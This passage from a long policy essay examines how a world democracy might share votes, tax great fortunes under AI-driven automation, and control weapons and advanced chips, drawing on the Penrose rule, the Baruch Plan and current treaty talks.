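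An assembly chosen by lottery also represents the world's population only roughly. A random sample of 105 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so if one assembly split 55 to 45, a second could easily reach the opposite result. That uncertainty is tolerable when an assembly only gives advice, but it would be hard to defend a decision to dismantle a company on that basis.

### What an equal vote means

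How a world body counts votes matters more if it can give orders, and "equal" can mean several things. The General Assembly gives each state one vote, a single worldwide election would give each person one vote, and a lottery gives everyone the same chance of a seat. If the 105 seats were filled strictly in proportion to population, India would usually get about 19 and the United States four or five, while Iceland would get one in about every 200 assemblies.

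Votes are hardest to share fairly in a council where each country casts all its votes as a bloc. In 1946, the British geneticist Lionel Penrose showed that giving each country votes in proportion to its population gives people in large countries too much influence. He measured influence by the chance that one person's vote changes the outcome.

Suppose N people vote yes or no on a question, and each is as likely to vote one way as the other, independently of everyone else. One person decides the result only if the others split evenly. With three voters, the other two split evenly half the time. With five, the other four split evenly in 6 of the 16 possible ways, or 37.5% of the time. When N = 2m + 1, the chance is

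(2m)! / (m! × m! × 2^(2m))

and for large N a standard approximation for factorials reduces this to

√(2 / πN) ≈ 0.8 / √N

The square root appears because the gap between yes and no votes among N voters is typically about √N, so an exact tie is one of roughly √N likely results. A voter in a country with four times as many people therefore has half the chance of casting the deciding vote.

The country then casts its bloc of w votes in the world council. If there are many countries and none is too large, the chance that its bloc changes the council's decision is roughly proportional to w. A citizen changes the world's decision only by changing the country's vote when that vote is itself decisive. Multiplying the two chances gives

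a citizen's influence ∝ w × 1/√N

This is the same for everyone only if w is proportional to √N.

The table applies the rule to India (1.46 billion people), the United States (340 million) and Iceland (395,000). It sets Iceland's votes to 1 and, for simplicity, counts everyone as a voter.

| Rule | Iceland | United States | India | Influence of one Indian compared with one Icelander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
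| One state, one vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | one sixty-first |
| Square root of population | 1 | 29 | 61 | equal |
| Proportional to population | 1 | 860 | 3,700 | 61 times |

An Indian has about one chance in 48,000 of deciding India's vote, and an Icelander has about one in 790 of deciding Iceland's. If votes were shared by population, India would have 3,700 times as many as Iceland, far more than it needs to offset this difference. Sharing votes by the square root of population would give India 61 times as many, which offsets it exactly. Poland argued for using this rule in the EU's council of governments in 2007, but lost.

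The derivation's weak point is its assumption that people vote independently, since voters in one country watch the same news and react to the same events. Suppose instead that the national mood could produce any level of support from 0 to 100% with equal probability. Every possible count of the others' votes is then equally likely, and the chance of a tie is 1/N. A country's fair number of votes would then be proportional to its population. In 2004, the statistician Andrew Gelman and two colleagues tested both patterns on American and European elections and found that the chance of a decisive vote was closer to 1/N. Penrose's rule is therefore a good answer when nothing is known about how people will vote, but it suits real electorates less well.

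The rule also applies only to delegations that vote as blocs, whereas delegates to the proposed UN assembly would vote as individuals, and supporters hope they will form parties across borders. For people to have equal influence in such a body, seats should be proportional to population. The Global Governance Forum's formula gives Iceland more than 400 times as many seats per person as India. Even if delegations voted as blocs, an Icelander would have about seven times an Indian's influence by Penrose's measure. The formula is best understood as a compromise between treating people equally and treating states equally, and it mostly benefits small countries.

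The compromise would also make the assembly cheaper to buy. If winning a seat cost $10 for each person it represented, an Icelandic seat would cost about $2 million and an Indian one about $860 million. A company that wanted to block a law could concentrate its money on the smallest countries, much as Montesinos paid only for the votes he needed. Allocating seats in proportion to population would remove this price difference, but dozens of countries would then be too small to have their own seat in a 600-member assembly.

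An older proposal, the "binding triad", would make General Assembly resolutions binding if the countries in favour accounted for large majorities of the world's states, population and economic output. This would make it harder for tiny states to pass a law by themselves, but it would also give richer countries more voting power. If the threshold were two-thirds, the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could block any law with the help of a few rich allies.

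Under the more egalitarian rules, the United States would have about 0.5% of the votes in a council of states and a little over 4% in a parliament based on population. People would not have an equal say if it had much more than 4%, so an egalitarian system would need some way to enforce its decisions on the country with most of the world's AI computing power.

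## Economic equality and the taxing of great fortunes across borders

Equal votes may not give people an equal say when some are far richer than others. The American philosopher John Rawls wanted a just society to protect the "fair value" of political liberties as well as the liberties themselves. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), he explained that people with similar abilities and motivation should have roughly the same chance of influencing policy and winning office, whatever their class. He didn't ask this of other freedoms. One person's prayer doesn't limit anyone else's, but parliamentary seats and voters' attention are limited, so a person who buys more influence leaves less for others. Rawls favoured limits on political donations and laws to keep property widely spread.

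The UN's regular budget is less than $4 billion a year, while Elon Musk alone has $890 billion. Money doesn't always win elections, and Republicans lost nearly all the statewide races in Texas in November 2026 despite Musk's backing. But if no person should be able to outspend the institutions meant to restrain them, a world democracy would need a much larger budget, or the largest fortunes would have to be much smaller. A tax on those fortunes could help raise the budget and shrink the fortunes.

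### How a share of wealth grows

Suppose the largest fortunes grow by 7% a year while the world's total wealth grows by 3%. Then

share after t years = today's share × (1.07 / 1.03)^t

The ratio in brackets is about 1.039, so the share doubles in about 18 years. The richest 0.001% own roughly 6% of the world's wealth today. At these rates they would own 12% after 18 years, 24% after 36 and 48% after 55. If taxes cut the growth of their fortunes to 5% a year, the ratio falls to 1.019 and their share takes 36 years to double.

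Everyone else would feel the effect well before the richest owned half of everything. After about 52 years, the richest would own three-sevenths, or 43%, of all wealth. Their gains would then use up all of the 3% growth, and the combined wealth of everyone else would stop growing.

The actual increase has been slower so far. The richest 0.001%'s share of wealth rose by about half between 1995 and 2025, and at that rate it would double in about 50 years. But wealth has also grown relative to the economy. The economist Gabriel Zucman told Paul Krugman (2026), in *Talking Again With Gabriel Zucman*, that American household wealth was 200% to 250% of annual output in 1980 and is more than 500% now. A group that held a constant 6% of that wealth could have bought 12% to 15% of the country's annual output in 1980 and could buy more than 30% today.

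Only a tax that removed the whole four-point gap in growth would keep the share constant. A smaller tax would slow the share's rise. Taxes also reduce founders' wealth faster than their control, because some technology companies give founders shares with ten votes each, and a founder can sell many of those before losing a majority of the votes.

### Taxing the rich in one place

In November 2026 Californians rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents with more than $1 billion. The vote was 52% against, and voters narrowly approved a ban on future state taxes on financial assets, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. Opponents spent ten times as much as supporters, and one committee raised more than $333 million.

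Billionaires had begun to leave before the vote. According to a Stanford University study described in CBS News' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire wealth tax*, those who left, including Google's founders, had put about $540 billion, or 30% of the state's billionaire wealth, out of the tax's reach. The study estimated that the tax might raise only $30 billion, while supporters expected $100 billion. Even on the lower estimate, the committee's $333 million was about 1% of what billionaires stood to pay, so it was a sensible investment for them.

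California is an extreme case, because a billionaire can move to Texas without changing passports, while the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. The state also relies heavily on income tax from the rich, which is why Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, opposed the measure. France has less to lose. In *Why ‘We Need To Tax Billionaires’*, Zucman calculates that if every French billionaire moved to the Cayman Islands, the country's tax revenue would fall by about 0.03%, because they route their income through holding companies and pay almost no income tax. This answers the fear of losing existing revenue, but it doesn't show that France could collect a new tax from people who had already left.

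In *Failures of Wealth Taxation* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Chris Edwards argues that wealth taxes raise little money, drive capital abroad and slow growth. A worldwide tax would deal with capital flight and any revenue lost to it. The effect on growth is a separate problem, and it could become more serious if machines replace workers.

### If machines do all the work

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more than others and earn higher returns. Most economists thought he was wrong about the past, because wages rise as owners accumulate equipment. Each piece of equipment earns less, and each worker becomes more valuable. For example, a workshop with two workers gains a lot from a second hammer but very little from a fifth. In rich countries the owners of capital have received between 20% and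 40% of income, with no lasting upward trend.

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, argues that AI will make Piketty right. If robots can do every job, the fifth robot needs no human to operate it and can be as useful as the first. Nearly all income would then go to whoever owns the robots.

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. Half the wealth of poorer Americans is in housing, which can't be used to make robots. Trammell and Patel think full automation could push the coefficient for income to about 0.95. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

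Inequality could keep rising. If capital returned 20% a year, and the rich reinvested 90% of their returns while everyone else reinvested 60%, the fortunes of the rich would grow by 18% a year and other people's savings by 12%. The ratio between the two would double about every 13 years. The rich may also get better returns, since the fastest-growing companies increasingly stay private and sell shares only to large investors. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now.

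Poor countries would lose their best way of catching up, which has been to import machines and employ underused workers to run them. Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital would be "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme."

The tax has to be worldwide because automation would make capital easier to move. Suppose an investor has equal holdings in two countries, and when one raises its tax, the investor puts all new profits into the other. If capital returns 5% a year, the low-tax country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after most of a decade, but at 100% a year this takes less than a year. Tax havens have small economies today because they have few workers, but robot factories could go anywhere.

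Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that the owners' share of income could rise a long way without approaching 100%. It would approach 100% only if people were worse value than machines at every task, or if capital kept accumulating forever. Investors will keep adding machines only while the next one earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. If new models make AI hardware lose 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, every additional machine has to earn 33% of its price a year, however many already exist. Albrecht thinks accumulation might stop with owners receiving 70% or 80% of income. This is a fair criticism of the forecast, but owners with 80% of all income would still be far more powerful than they are now.

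Albrecht also argues that a capital tax would hurt workers for as long as the economy still employs people. Suppose savers insist on earning 5% after tax. Without a tax, firms install machines until the last one earns 5%. If the government takes half of the return, a machine has to earn 10% to be worth installing, so firms install fewer, and workers with fewer machines produce less and earn less. A worldwide tax doesn't solve this, because people can avoid it by spending their money instead of saving it.

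That argument is weaker against a tax on great fortunes alone. People below the threshold would pay nothing, so in Albrecht's model they would still be willing to finance a machine that earned 5%, and their investment could gradually replace what the rich withdrew. Governments can also give the revenue to workers, as the blogger Zvi points out in *Dos Capital*, a long review of the debate.

Some economists would tax spending instead, since that doesn't penalise saving. Trammell and Patel accept that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would be more efficient in a simple automated economy, but a few people would still end up owning all the capital. This is the wrong tax for preventing concentrated power, because someone who owns a million robots but lives modestly would pay very little. Taxes on land and minerals aren't enough on their own either, because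 natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income.

It is safer to establish a tax on autonomous AI systems while workers are still needed. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) compare taxing these systems to deciding how much fish to take from a growing stock, and find that the best rate depends on how much people value the future. But waiting to collect more revenue later assumes that voters will still be able to collect it. Zvi doubts that an electorate with no economic or military power could impose such a tax on those who have both. Trammell and Patel reply that ordinary people might keep some power through their capacity for destruction, since AI could make dangerous weapons easier to build. A government would probably respond to that threat with more surveillance, though.

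### The tax on billionaires

Zucman has proposed that billionaires pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax each year, counting the other taxes they already pay. Someone with $10 billion who pays $30 million in income tax would owe another $170 million, while someone with the same wealth who pays $200 million would owe nothing more. In a 2024 report for Brazil, which then chaired the G20 group of large economies, Zucman estimated that governments could raise $200 billion to $250 billion a year from about 3,000 people.

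In July 2024, G20 finance ministers agreed to cooperate to tax the very rich effectively while fully respecting each country's sovereignty, but they set no tax rate or deadline. The American treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, saw no need for a global agreement, and none has been reached since.

France came closer on its own. In February 2025 the lower house of its parliament approved a 2% minimum tax on fortunes above €100 million, but the Senate blocked it, as Zucman told the Greek newspaper Ta Nea in *Gabriel Zucman στα «ΝΕΑ»* (2026). The lower house then rejected the idea in October 2025. Zucman still expects the tax to pass eventually.

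Zucman bases the tax on wealth because the rich can easily arrange to have little or no taxable income. Xavier Timbeau (2026), in *Why and How Should the Richest Be Taxed?*, agrees that they pay too little but thinks wealth is a poor guide to what a particular person earns. Nobody knows what a private company is worth until someone buys part of it, so owners who fear the tax might avoid raising money from investors or listing on a stock exchange. Timbeau would instead tax all capital gains when the owner sells an asset, gives it away or dies. That would be easier to assess, but a founder who never sold could keep the fortune, and the control that comes with it, for life. If the aim is to prevent concentrated power, Zucman's tax is better, even though wealth is hard to value.

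Even so, a 2% tax would offset only about half of the four-point gap in the first example above, and a third of the six-point gap in the automated economy.

### The minimum tax on companies

Governments have made more progress on taxing companies. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed, through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they report them. If a company reports $1 billion of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%, it pays $100 million less than the minimum. That country can collect the difference itself with a top-up tax. If it doesn't, the company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the company operates may. A tax haven therefore gains nothing by keeping its rate low, and a company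 can't avoid the minimum by having a friendly government at home.

Donald Trump declared on his first day back in office, in January 2025, that the global minimum tax deal had no force in the United States. Congress then considered extra taxes on investors from countries that applied it to American companies. In June the other members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, agreed to an exemption, and Congress dropped the plan. The wider group of 147 countries and territories accepted the exemption in January 2026, according to the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*.

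American groups can now choose to owe nothing under the rules that let a parent company's country or a third country collect the shortfall, according to Weil's *OECD Inclusive Framework Reaches Agreement On Pillar Two "Side-By-Side" Package* (2026). Only the country where they report the profit can still charge them a top-up. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called this "a historic victory in preserving U.S. sovereignty" (dpa-AFX, *US-based Companies Exempted From Global Tax Plan*, 2026).

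The United States still taxes the companies, through its own 15% minimum tax on large companies' reported profits and a tax on some of their lightly taxed foreign income. But other governments lose revenue and the ability to act when Washington doesn't. In *The Pillar Two "Side-by-Side" Safe Harbour* (2026), the law firm Macfarlanes expects Britain to lose part of the £2 billion or more a year it once hoped to raise from the global minimum tax, and thinks a few multinationals might move their headquarters to America.

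This counts against the economic half of premise 3. The rule that let third countries collect the tax was a way to enforce it without a world government, but the United States, which has the largest technology companies, got out of it by threatening to retaliate. Majority voting in a world parliament would take away an American veto, but the United States did not use a veto here. To enforce the rule, the other countries would have had to accept the retaliation.

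### A tax treaty at the United Nations

Developing countries have long complained that rich countries write the tax rules at the OECD. At the UN, where every government has one vote, a committee has been negotiating a Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation since 2025. The United States walked out of the first session. The July 2026 draft had 28 articles and would create a conference of member states to oversee the treaty and adopt further agreements (EY, *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation*, 2026). The African Group wants that conference to decide by simple majority (Pinner, *Africa Wants Majority Voting For Future UN Tax Pact Decisions*, 2026).

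Article 6 of the United Nations' *Co Lead's Draft Framework Convention Template* (January 2026) covers the very rich. It would oblige governments to act against tax avoidance and share information about how the rich avoid tax, but it would only require governments to "explore coordinated approaches" to taxing them.

Negotiators took up the article again in Nairobi at the start of December. Sierra Leone complained that it "ensures effective discussion about taxation" and wanted to replace "explore" with "adopt, develop and implement", according to *UN tax convention*, a running account by the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group. But some countries outside the rich world also resisted. Malaysia opposed global wealth taxes, and the Philippines, Iran and Papua New Guinea stressed national sovereignty, so a body where poor countries have most of the votes would not necessarily tax billionaires.

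The treaty's final text is due in September 2027. Valori's *Una Cop sulla cooperazione fiscale?* reports that a simple majority, which developing countries can easily supply, would be enough to adopt it. But the treaty would bind only the countries that ratify it, and the UN couldn't make anyone comply. Some experts fear a "tax jungle" in which developing countries apply one set of rules, rich countries apply another, and companies refuse to pay twice.

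### Whether voters choose equality

A world democracy would have more power than a UN committee, but its voters would have to want equality and be able to get it. Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the nineteenth century implies that poor people with votes will tax the rich. They tested the general idea with Suresh Naidu and Pascual Restrepo in *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* (2015), using data from many countries between 1960 and 2010. Democracy raised tax revenue as a share of the economy by about 16% in the long run, so a country that collected 20% of its income in tax would collect about 23%. But they found no reliable effect of democracy on income inequality.

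The study suggests that a new democracy may fail to reduce inequality because the rich capture it, the middle class directs the spending to itself, or freer markets let some people pull ahead. Figures on inequality are patchy, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, South Africa is a discouraging example, because its inequality reached a record high twenty years after all its adults got the vote.

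In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied twenty countries over two centuries and found that extending the vote did little to raise taxes on the rich, whereas mass mobilisation for war raised them a great deal. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage think voters accepted such rates as fair compensation, because governments were sending poor men to fight while the rich stayed at home and often profited from the war.

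A world democracy would have no foreign enemy, and drone armies don't need conscripts, so campaigners for taxing great fortunes would need a fairness argument that doesn't rely on wartime sacrifice. They might argue that AI companies built their systems out of everyone's writing, but nobody knows whether that would persuade voters as well as war did.

Surveys are more encouraging. Adrien Fabre's *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* (2025) reports a survey of 12,001 people in eleven rich countries, including the United States, Japan, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Among respondents who were not indifferent, 81% accepted a 2% tax on billionaires' wealth, and 64% accepted a much more radical plan. That plan would move 5% of the world's income to poorer countries by taxing the richest 3% of people, at rates from 15% on income above $80,000 to 45% above $1 million.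 When respondents could design their own worldwide redistribution, nearly half chose one that would make them poorer.

Support for a wealth tax that gave 30% of its revenue to low-income countries was 74% if every country joined and still 68% if only some did. Fabre also cites a worldwide survey by Alexander Cappelen and colleagues that found broad support for a coordinated tax on billionaires. The survey showed that people underestimate how many others favour such a tax.

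People may give generous answers to strangers without meaning them. In an earlier study, Fabre and colleagues tested this by asking 8,000 people in the United States and four western European countries about a global climate plan that would cost those countries money. They found no sign of exaggeration when they used a technique that hides each person's answer, and most people were willing to sign a petition. A made-up negative media campaign cut support by 11 points, which is not enough to defeat a policy that three-quarters of people like. However, a real campaign lasts for months, and California's billionaires could pay for a very large one.

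The more serious weakness is that few people care very much, so a majority can easily lose to a few hundred people who each stand to lose billions. When Fabre asked respondents what worried them, they rarely mentioned global inequality, and most were worried about the cost of living. Adding a worldwide tax on millionaires to a political programme made people only four percentage points more likely to choose it.

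### A tax office for the world

A world authority that could tax every great fortune would itself be extremely powerful. It could ruin an opponent with an invented tax bill or spend its revenue to buy support. Dividing the work could limit this danger. A world parliament could set a minimum rate while national tax offices collected the money, and other countries could collect whatever a member left uncollected, as in the original company tax. The authority would then handle little money, but it would also have less to spend on restraining a powerful company.

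To tax great fortunes, a world democracy would need to know only what the very rich own. Fewer than 100,000 people have more than €100 million, so a register of their holdings would cover far fewer people than the files a secret police keeps on a whole population.

Many founders have little cash and would want to pay the tax in shares. If the authority took 2% of a founder's holding every year and kept it, it would own half of the original stake after 35 years. By then, a tax meant to disperse power would have given one institution control of the largest companies in the world. The authority should therefore have to sell the shares or distribute them to the public.

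Zucman replies that no evidence links growth to billionaires' freedom from tax, and that Europe's growth in the twentieth century depended on public spending on schools, health and infrastructure. This is persuasive for an economy that runs on skilled workers, but less so for one that runs on robots, where growth comes from new capital. If capital returns 20% a year and owners reinvest three-quarters of that return, the economy grows by 15% a year. A 2% tax on all capital, with people spending the proceeds, would reduce growth to 13%. The economy would then double in 5.7 years instead of 5, which seems an acceptable delay for keeping power dispersed.

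The harm would be much greater if a large country refused to join. If its economy grew 15% a year while the others grew 13%, it would take about 40 years to double in size relative to them. But investors everywhere would also have a reason to build their next factories there, and with capital returning 20% a year, they could shift most of it quickly. Trammell and Patel warn that the country's economy might soon be larger than the rest of the world's combined, and that it could then use its military and economic power to threaten anyone who tried to punish it.

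## Common control of weapons and dangerous technology

A country that refused to join a worldwide tax and then outgrew all the others could ignore fines and court orders. The others could make it obey only if together they had more force, and whoever commanded that force would then hold the most military power. This makes the military half of premise 3 harder than the economic half.

The Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a federation of princes, which Rousseau reviewed. It had no army of its own. If a prince broke the treaty, the others would arm and attack together at common expense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But each prince would rather leave the fighting to the others. Today the rest of the world spends twice as much on its armed forces as the United States does. If the United States broke such a treaty and countries with half of that spending didn't join the fight,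 the two sides would spend about the same.

Disarmament would reduce the size of the world force needed. A world force that matched American military spending would cost about $950 billion a year. If every country cut its forces by 90%, the largest national army would cost $95 billion a year and all of them together about $290 billion. A world force costing $120 billion could then defeat any one country but not all of them united. Spending is only a rough guide to strength, but a force of about that relative size would be the safest. Creating these conditions would require the strongest country to disarm while others might be cheating. In 1946 the United States offered to do this with its atomic bombs, on conditions.

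### The Baruch Plan

That January the State Department asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, led the group, and J. Robert Oppenheimer was its physicist. They first tried to design an inspection system to enforce a ban on bombs, but soon decided that inspection alone would fail. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) explain in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that power stations and bombs need the same uranium and most of the same plants, so a country could do much of the work on a bomb legally. Guarding a single enrichment plant would take about 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank. Few able scientists would want the job, and inspectors could easily overlook a factory that used a process unknown to them.

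The consultants therefore proposed an international authority that would own the dangerous activities. It would run the uranium mines, the plants that made bomb material and all research on explosives, while countries could do other research and run safer reactors under licence. Inspectors would no longer have to work out what a government meant to do with an enrichment plant, because having one would break the rules. This was practical because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. The authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would hold them all if the system collapsed. The consultants thought a government that seized the plants on its territory would need about a year to make a threatening number of bombs, giving the others time to respond.

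Their report became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and the official who oversaw the work. Bernard Baruch, a financier, turned it into the American proposal and presented it at the United Nations on June 14, 1946. Mining companies had objected to international ownership, so Baruch let countries keep their mines under the authority's supervision. He also added penalties for violations. In his speech, reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he listed offences ranging from possessing a bomb to obstructing the authority, and said that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment. According to a 1972 study for the U.S. Congress, the United States had itself wanted the veto a year earlier because it would not let other countries order American troops into battle.

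The order of steps caused as much disagreement as the veto. Under Baruch's plan, the authority would start by surveying the world's uranium. The United States would hand over its plants and knowledge in stages and give up its bombs once the controls were working, but Baruch gave no dates. Five days after he presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy them all within three months, then work out how to verify compliance. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

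Either order left one side exposed. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have given up its bombs while the Soviet Union kept a much larger army and nobody checked whether it was building bombs of its own. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have revealed where its uranium was, and the United States could then have abandoned the deal and kept both the information and its bombs. The US commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its secret research and its secret uranium, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Smaller steps could have made the disarmament fairer, since the United States could have destroyed its bombs a few at a time, but the Soviet Union still could not have taken back any information it had revealed.

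In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But Soviet negotiators later offered only periodic visits to plants that a government had declared, and almost nothing on hidden ones. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed the plan in the Security Council in 1948 and tested its first bomb in August 1949.

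### Why the plan failed

Historians disagree about whether either government was sincere. Shane Maddock argues that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda. Others doubt that Stalin would have accepted any plan, since in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) think there were more than enough reasons for the Baruch Plan to fail. American officials expected their monopoly to last for many years and wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe. The American and Soviet governments were also quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran. Even without those quarrels, inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Soviet leaders like a threat to their state's survival. This last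 explanation is the most worrying for anyone planning a similar system today, because it would apply even to governments that sincerely wanted an agreement.

Zaidi and Dafoe also think the veto probably made no difference. If a great power broke the rules, the only real penalty was war. A veto could not stop other countries from fighting, and abolishing it would not have made them willing to fight. Reformers who focus on UN voting rules face the same problem.

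Nobody tried international ownership, so the proposal's failure is only weak evidence about whether it would have worked. The consultants got some of the science wrong. They hoped to treat uranium so that it could fuel reactors but not bombs, which nobody had managed 25 years later. Prospectors also found uranium in unexpected places. A system that depends on controlling one scarce material needs the power to change its rules if the material turns out to be less scarce than it seemed.

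### A police force for the world

The UN's founders planned to give it a military force. Article 43 of the UN Charter commits members to provide troops to the Security Council under agreements to be negotiated later. In 1947 the United States suggested a force of 20 divisions and 3,800 aircraft, while the Soviet Union suggested 12 divisions and 1,200 aircraft. The Soviet Union also wanted all five permanent members to contribute equally, which would have limited the force to what the weakest could supply. They never agreed, and no country has ever signed an Article 43 agreement. Today, governments lend soldiers to the UN for one peacekeeping mission at a time.

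Two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, published a much bolder plan in *World Peace Through World Law* (1958). Every country would cut its forces by a tenth of their original size each year for ten years, until it had only lightly armed police. A world force of several hundred thousand professionals would grow as national armies shrank. It would recruit people directly instead of using troops provided by governments, and no more than 3% of its members could come from any one country. A separate UN agency would keep some nuclear weapons, which the General Assembly could release to the force if someone used such weapons or was about to.

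Equal percentage cuts deal with part of the problem from 1946. If one country has 100 tanks and its rival has 50, they will have 50 and 25 after five years, so the ratio between them stays the same. But cheating becomes more rewarding as the cuts go on, because five hidden tanks matter far more against a country that has none than against one that has 100.

Clark and Sohn's plan would also leave countries unable to resist the world force, because without national armies, even a small world force would be stronger than everyone else combined. The main protection within the ranks was the 3% limit on soldiers from any one country, which meant that plotters who wanted half the force on their side would have to recruit from at least 17 countries. That protection would disappear if machines replaced the soldiers.

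### Finding chips instead of uranium

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. They are hard to make, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the best ones with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The largest data centres also use so much electricity that they are hard to hide.

The model itself is much harder to control. A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit on a drive the size of a phone, and anyone with the file could copy it. Inspectors could weigh uranium to check that none was missing, but stealing a copy of a file leaves the original in place, so inspectors would have to concentrate on the chips that run the models.

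This could mean inspecting some very small sites. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop companies from building superhuman AI, drafted a treaty that would require monitoring of any group of more than 16 advanced chips. Two ordinary servers can hold 16 such chips, whereas the wartime uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was half a mile long. The limits would also have to keep tightening. If better methods cut the computing power needed to build a dangerous model by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take fewer than 4,000 in three years.

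Unlike their predecessors, AI inspectors might be able to check a rule without learning many secrets. A device attached to the chips could record a sealed fingerprint of each piece of work. Inspectors would later rerun a random sample inside a secure building to see whether the fingerprints matched and the work was legal. If 1% of the work broke the rules and they checked 300 pieces, the chance that they would find no violations would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. This could ease the problem that Zaidi and Dafoe describe, but it would work only on chips the inspectors knew about. If the world had 20 million advanced chips and inspectors lost track of 1%, someone could have 200,000 uninspected chips.

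In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) suggest combining six largely independent methods of checking compliance, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat all six. The methods include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices, and protection for whistleblowers. They think governments could eventually verify an agreement this way, but much of the equipment does not exist yet or has not been tested by serious attempts to break it. They also warn that the monitoring would need safeguards against people using it to gain power.

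AI differs from nuclear weapons in two further ways that make control harder. Zaidi and Dafoe note that once a country has enough bombs to survive an attack and strike back, more bombs add little, while there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. A country therefore could not keep a small, sufficient amount of AI as insurance. Also, a government that seized a data centre could start using it the same day rather than a year later.

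International ownership would reduce the need for inspections, as it would have in 1946. Baruch wanted the authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge so that it could recognise violations. An AI authority run on the same principle would own the world's most capable AI, and a group that captured the authority would gain the decisive strategic advantage it was supposed to prevent. It would be safer to let the authority shut down others' computers but forbid it to build the strongest models itself, even though its inspectors might then not understand everything they found.

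### Soldiers who refuse

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained President Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup soon collapsed. Two years earlier in China, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him and sent the army in under other commanders. Refusal checks a ruler's power when enough people refuse, or when the ruler can't replace them in time.

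Suppose a coup needs ten units and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If the commanders decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 35%. If the units are robots running the same software, they will all make the same decision, and the chance that all ten obey is 90%. Real commanders watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent either. But a plotter could test the software in private as often as necessary, whereas testing the commanders would risk exposure.

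The same uniformity could make machines a better check on coups than people are. If designers could build software that refused illegal orders 99% of the time, a coup that relied on these machines would be far less likely to succeed than one that relied on human soldiers. But whoever controls the software could remove that safeguard from every machine at once.

A disarmament treaty for automated armies would therefore have to limit how many armed machines one person could command, as well as the total number of machines. Inspectors could count drones, but they would find it very hard to enforce the limit on command, since a software update could remove the need for other people's approval overnight.

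### Talks on autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that many military drones aren't autonomous weapons, because a remote operator makes those decisions.

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a 128-member 1980 convention on inhumane weapons. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. At a conference in Geneva that ended on November 21, around 100 countries wanted binding rules and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Members agreed only to spend two more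 years developing an "instrument", which may or may not be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)).

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen that month. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

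A binding agreement on human control of weapons could save many civilian lives, since an accountable person would have to decide whom to attack. It would do much less to prevent concentrated power, because a president who personally approved every target for an army of robots would comply with it. Soldiers can check a leader's power by refusing orders. To preserve that check, a treaty would have to require that many people have the right and the practical ability to refuse.

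### Dividing control of force

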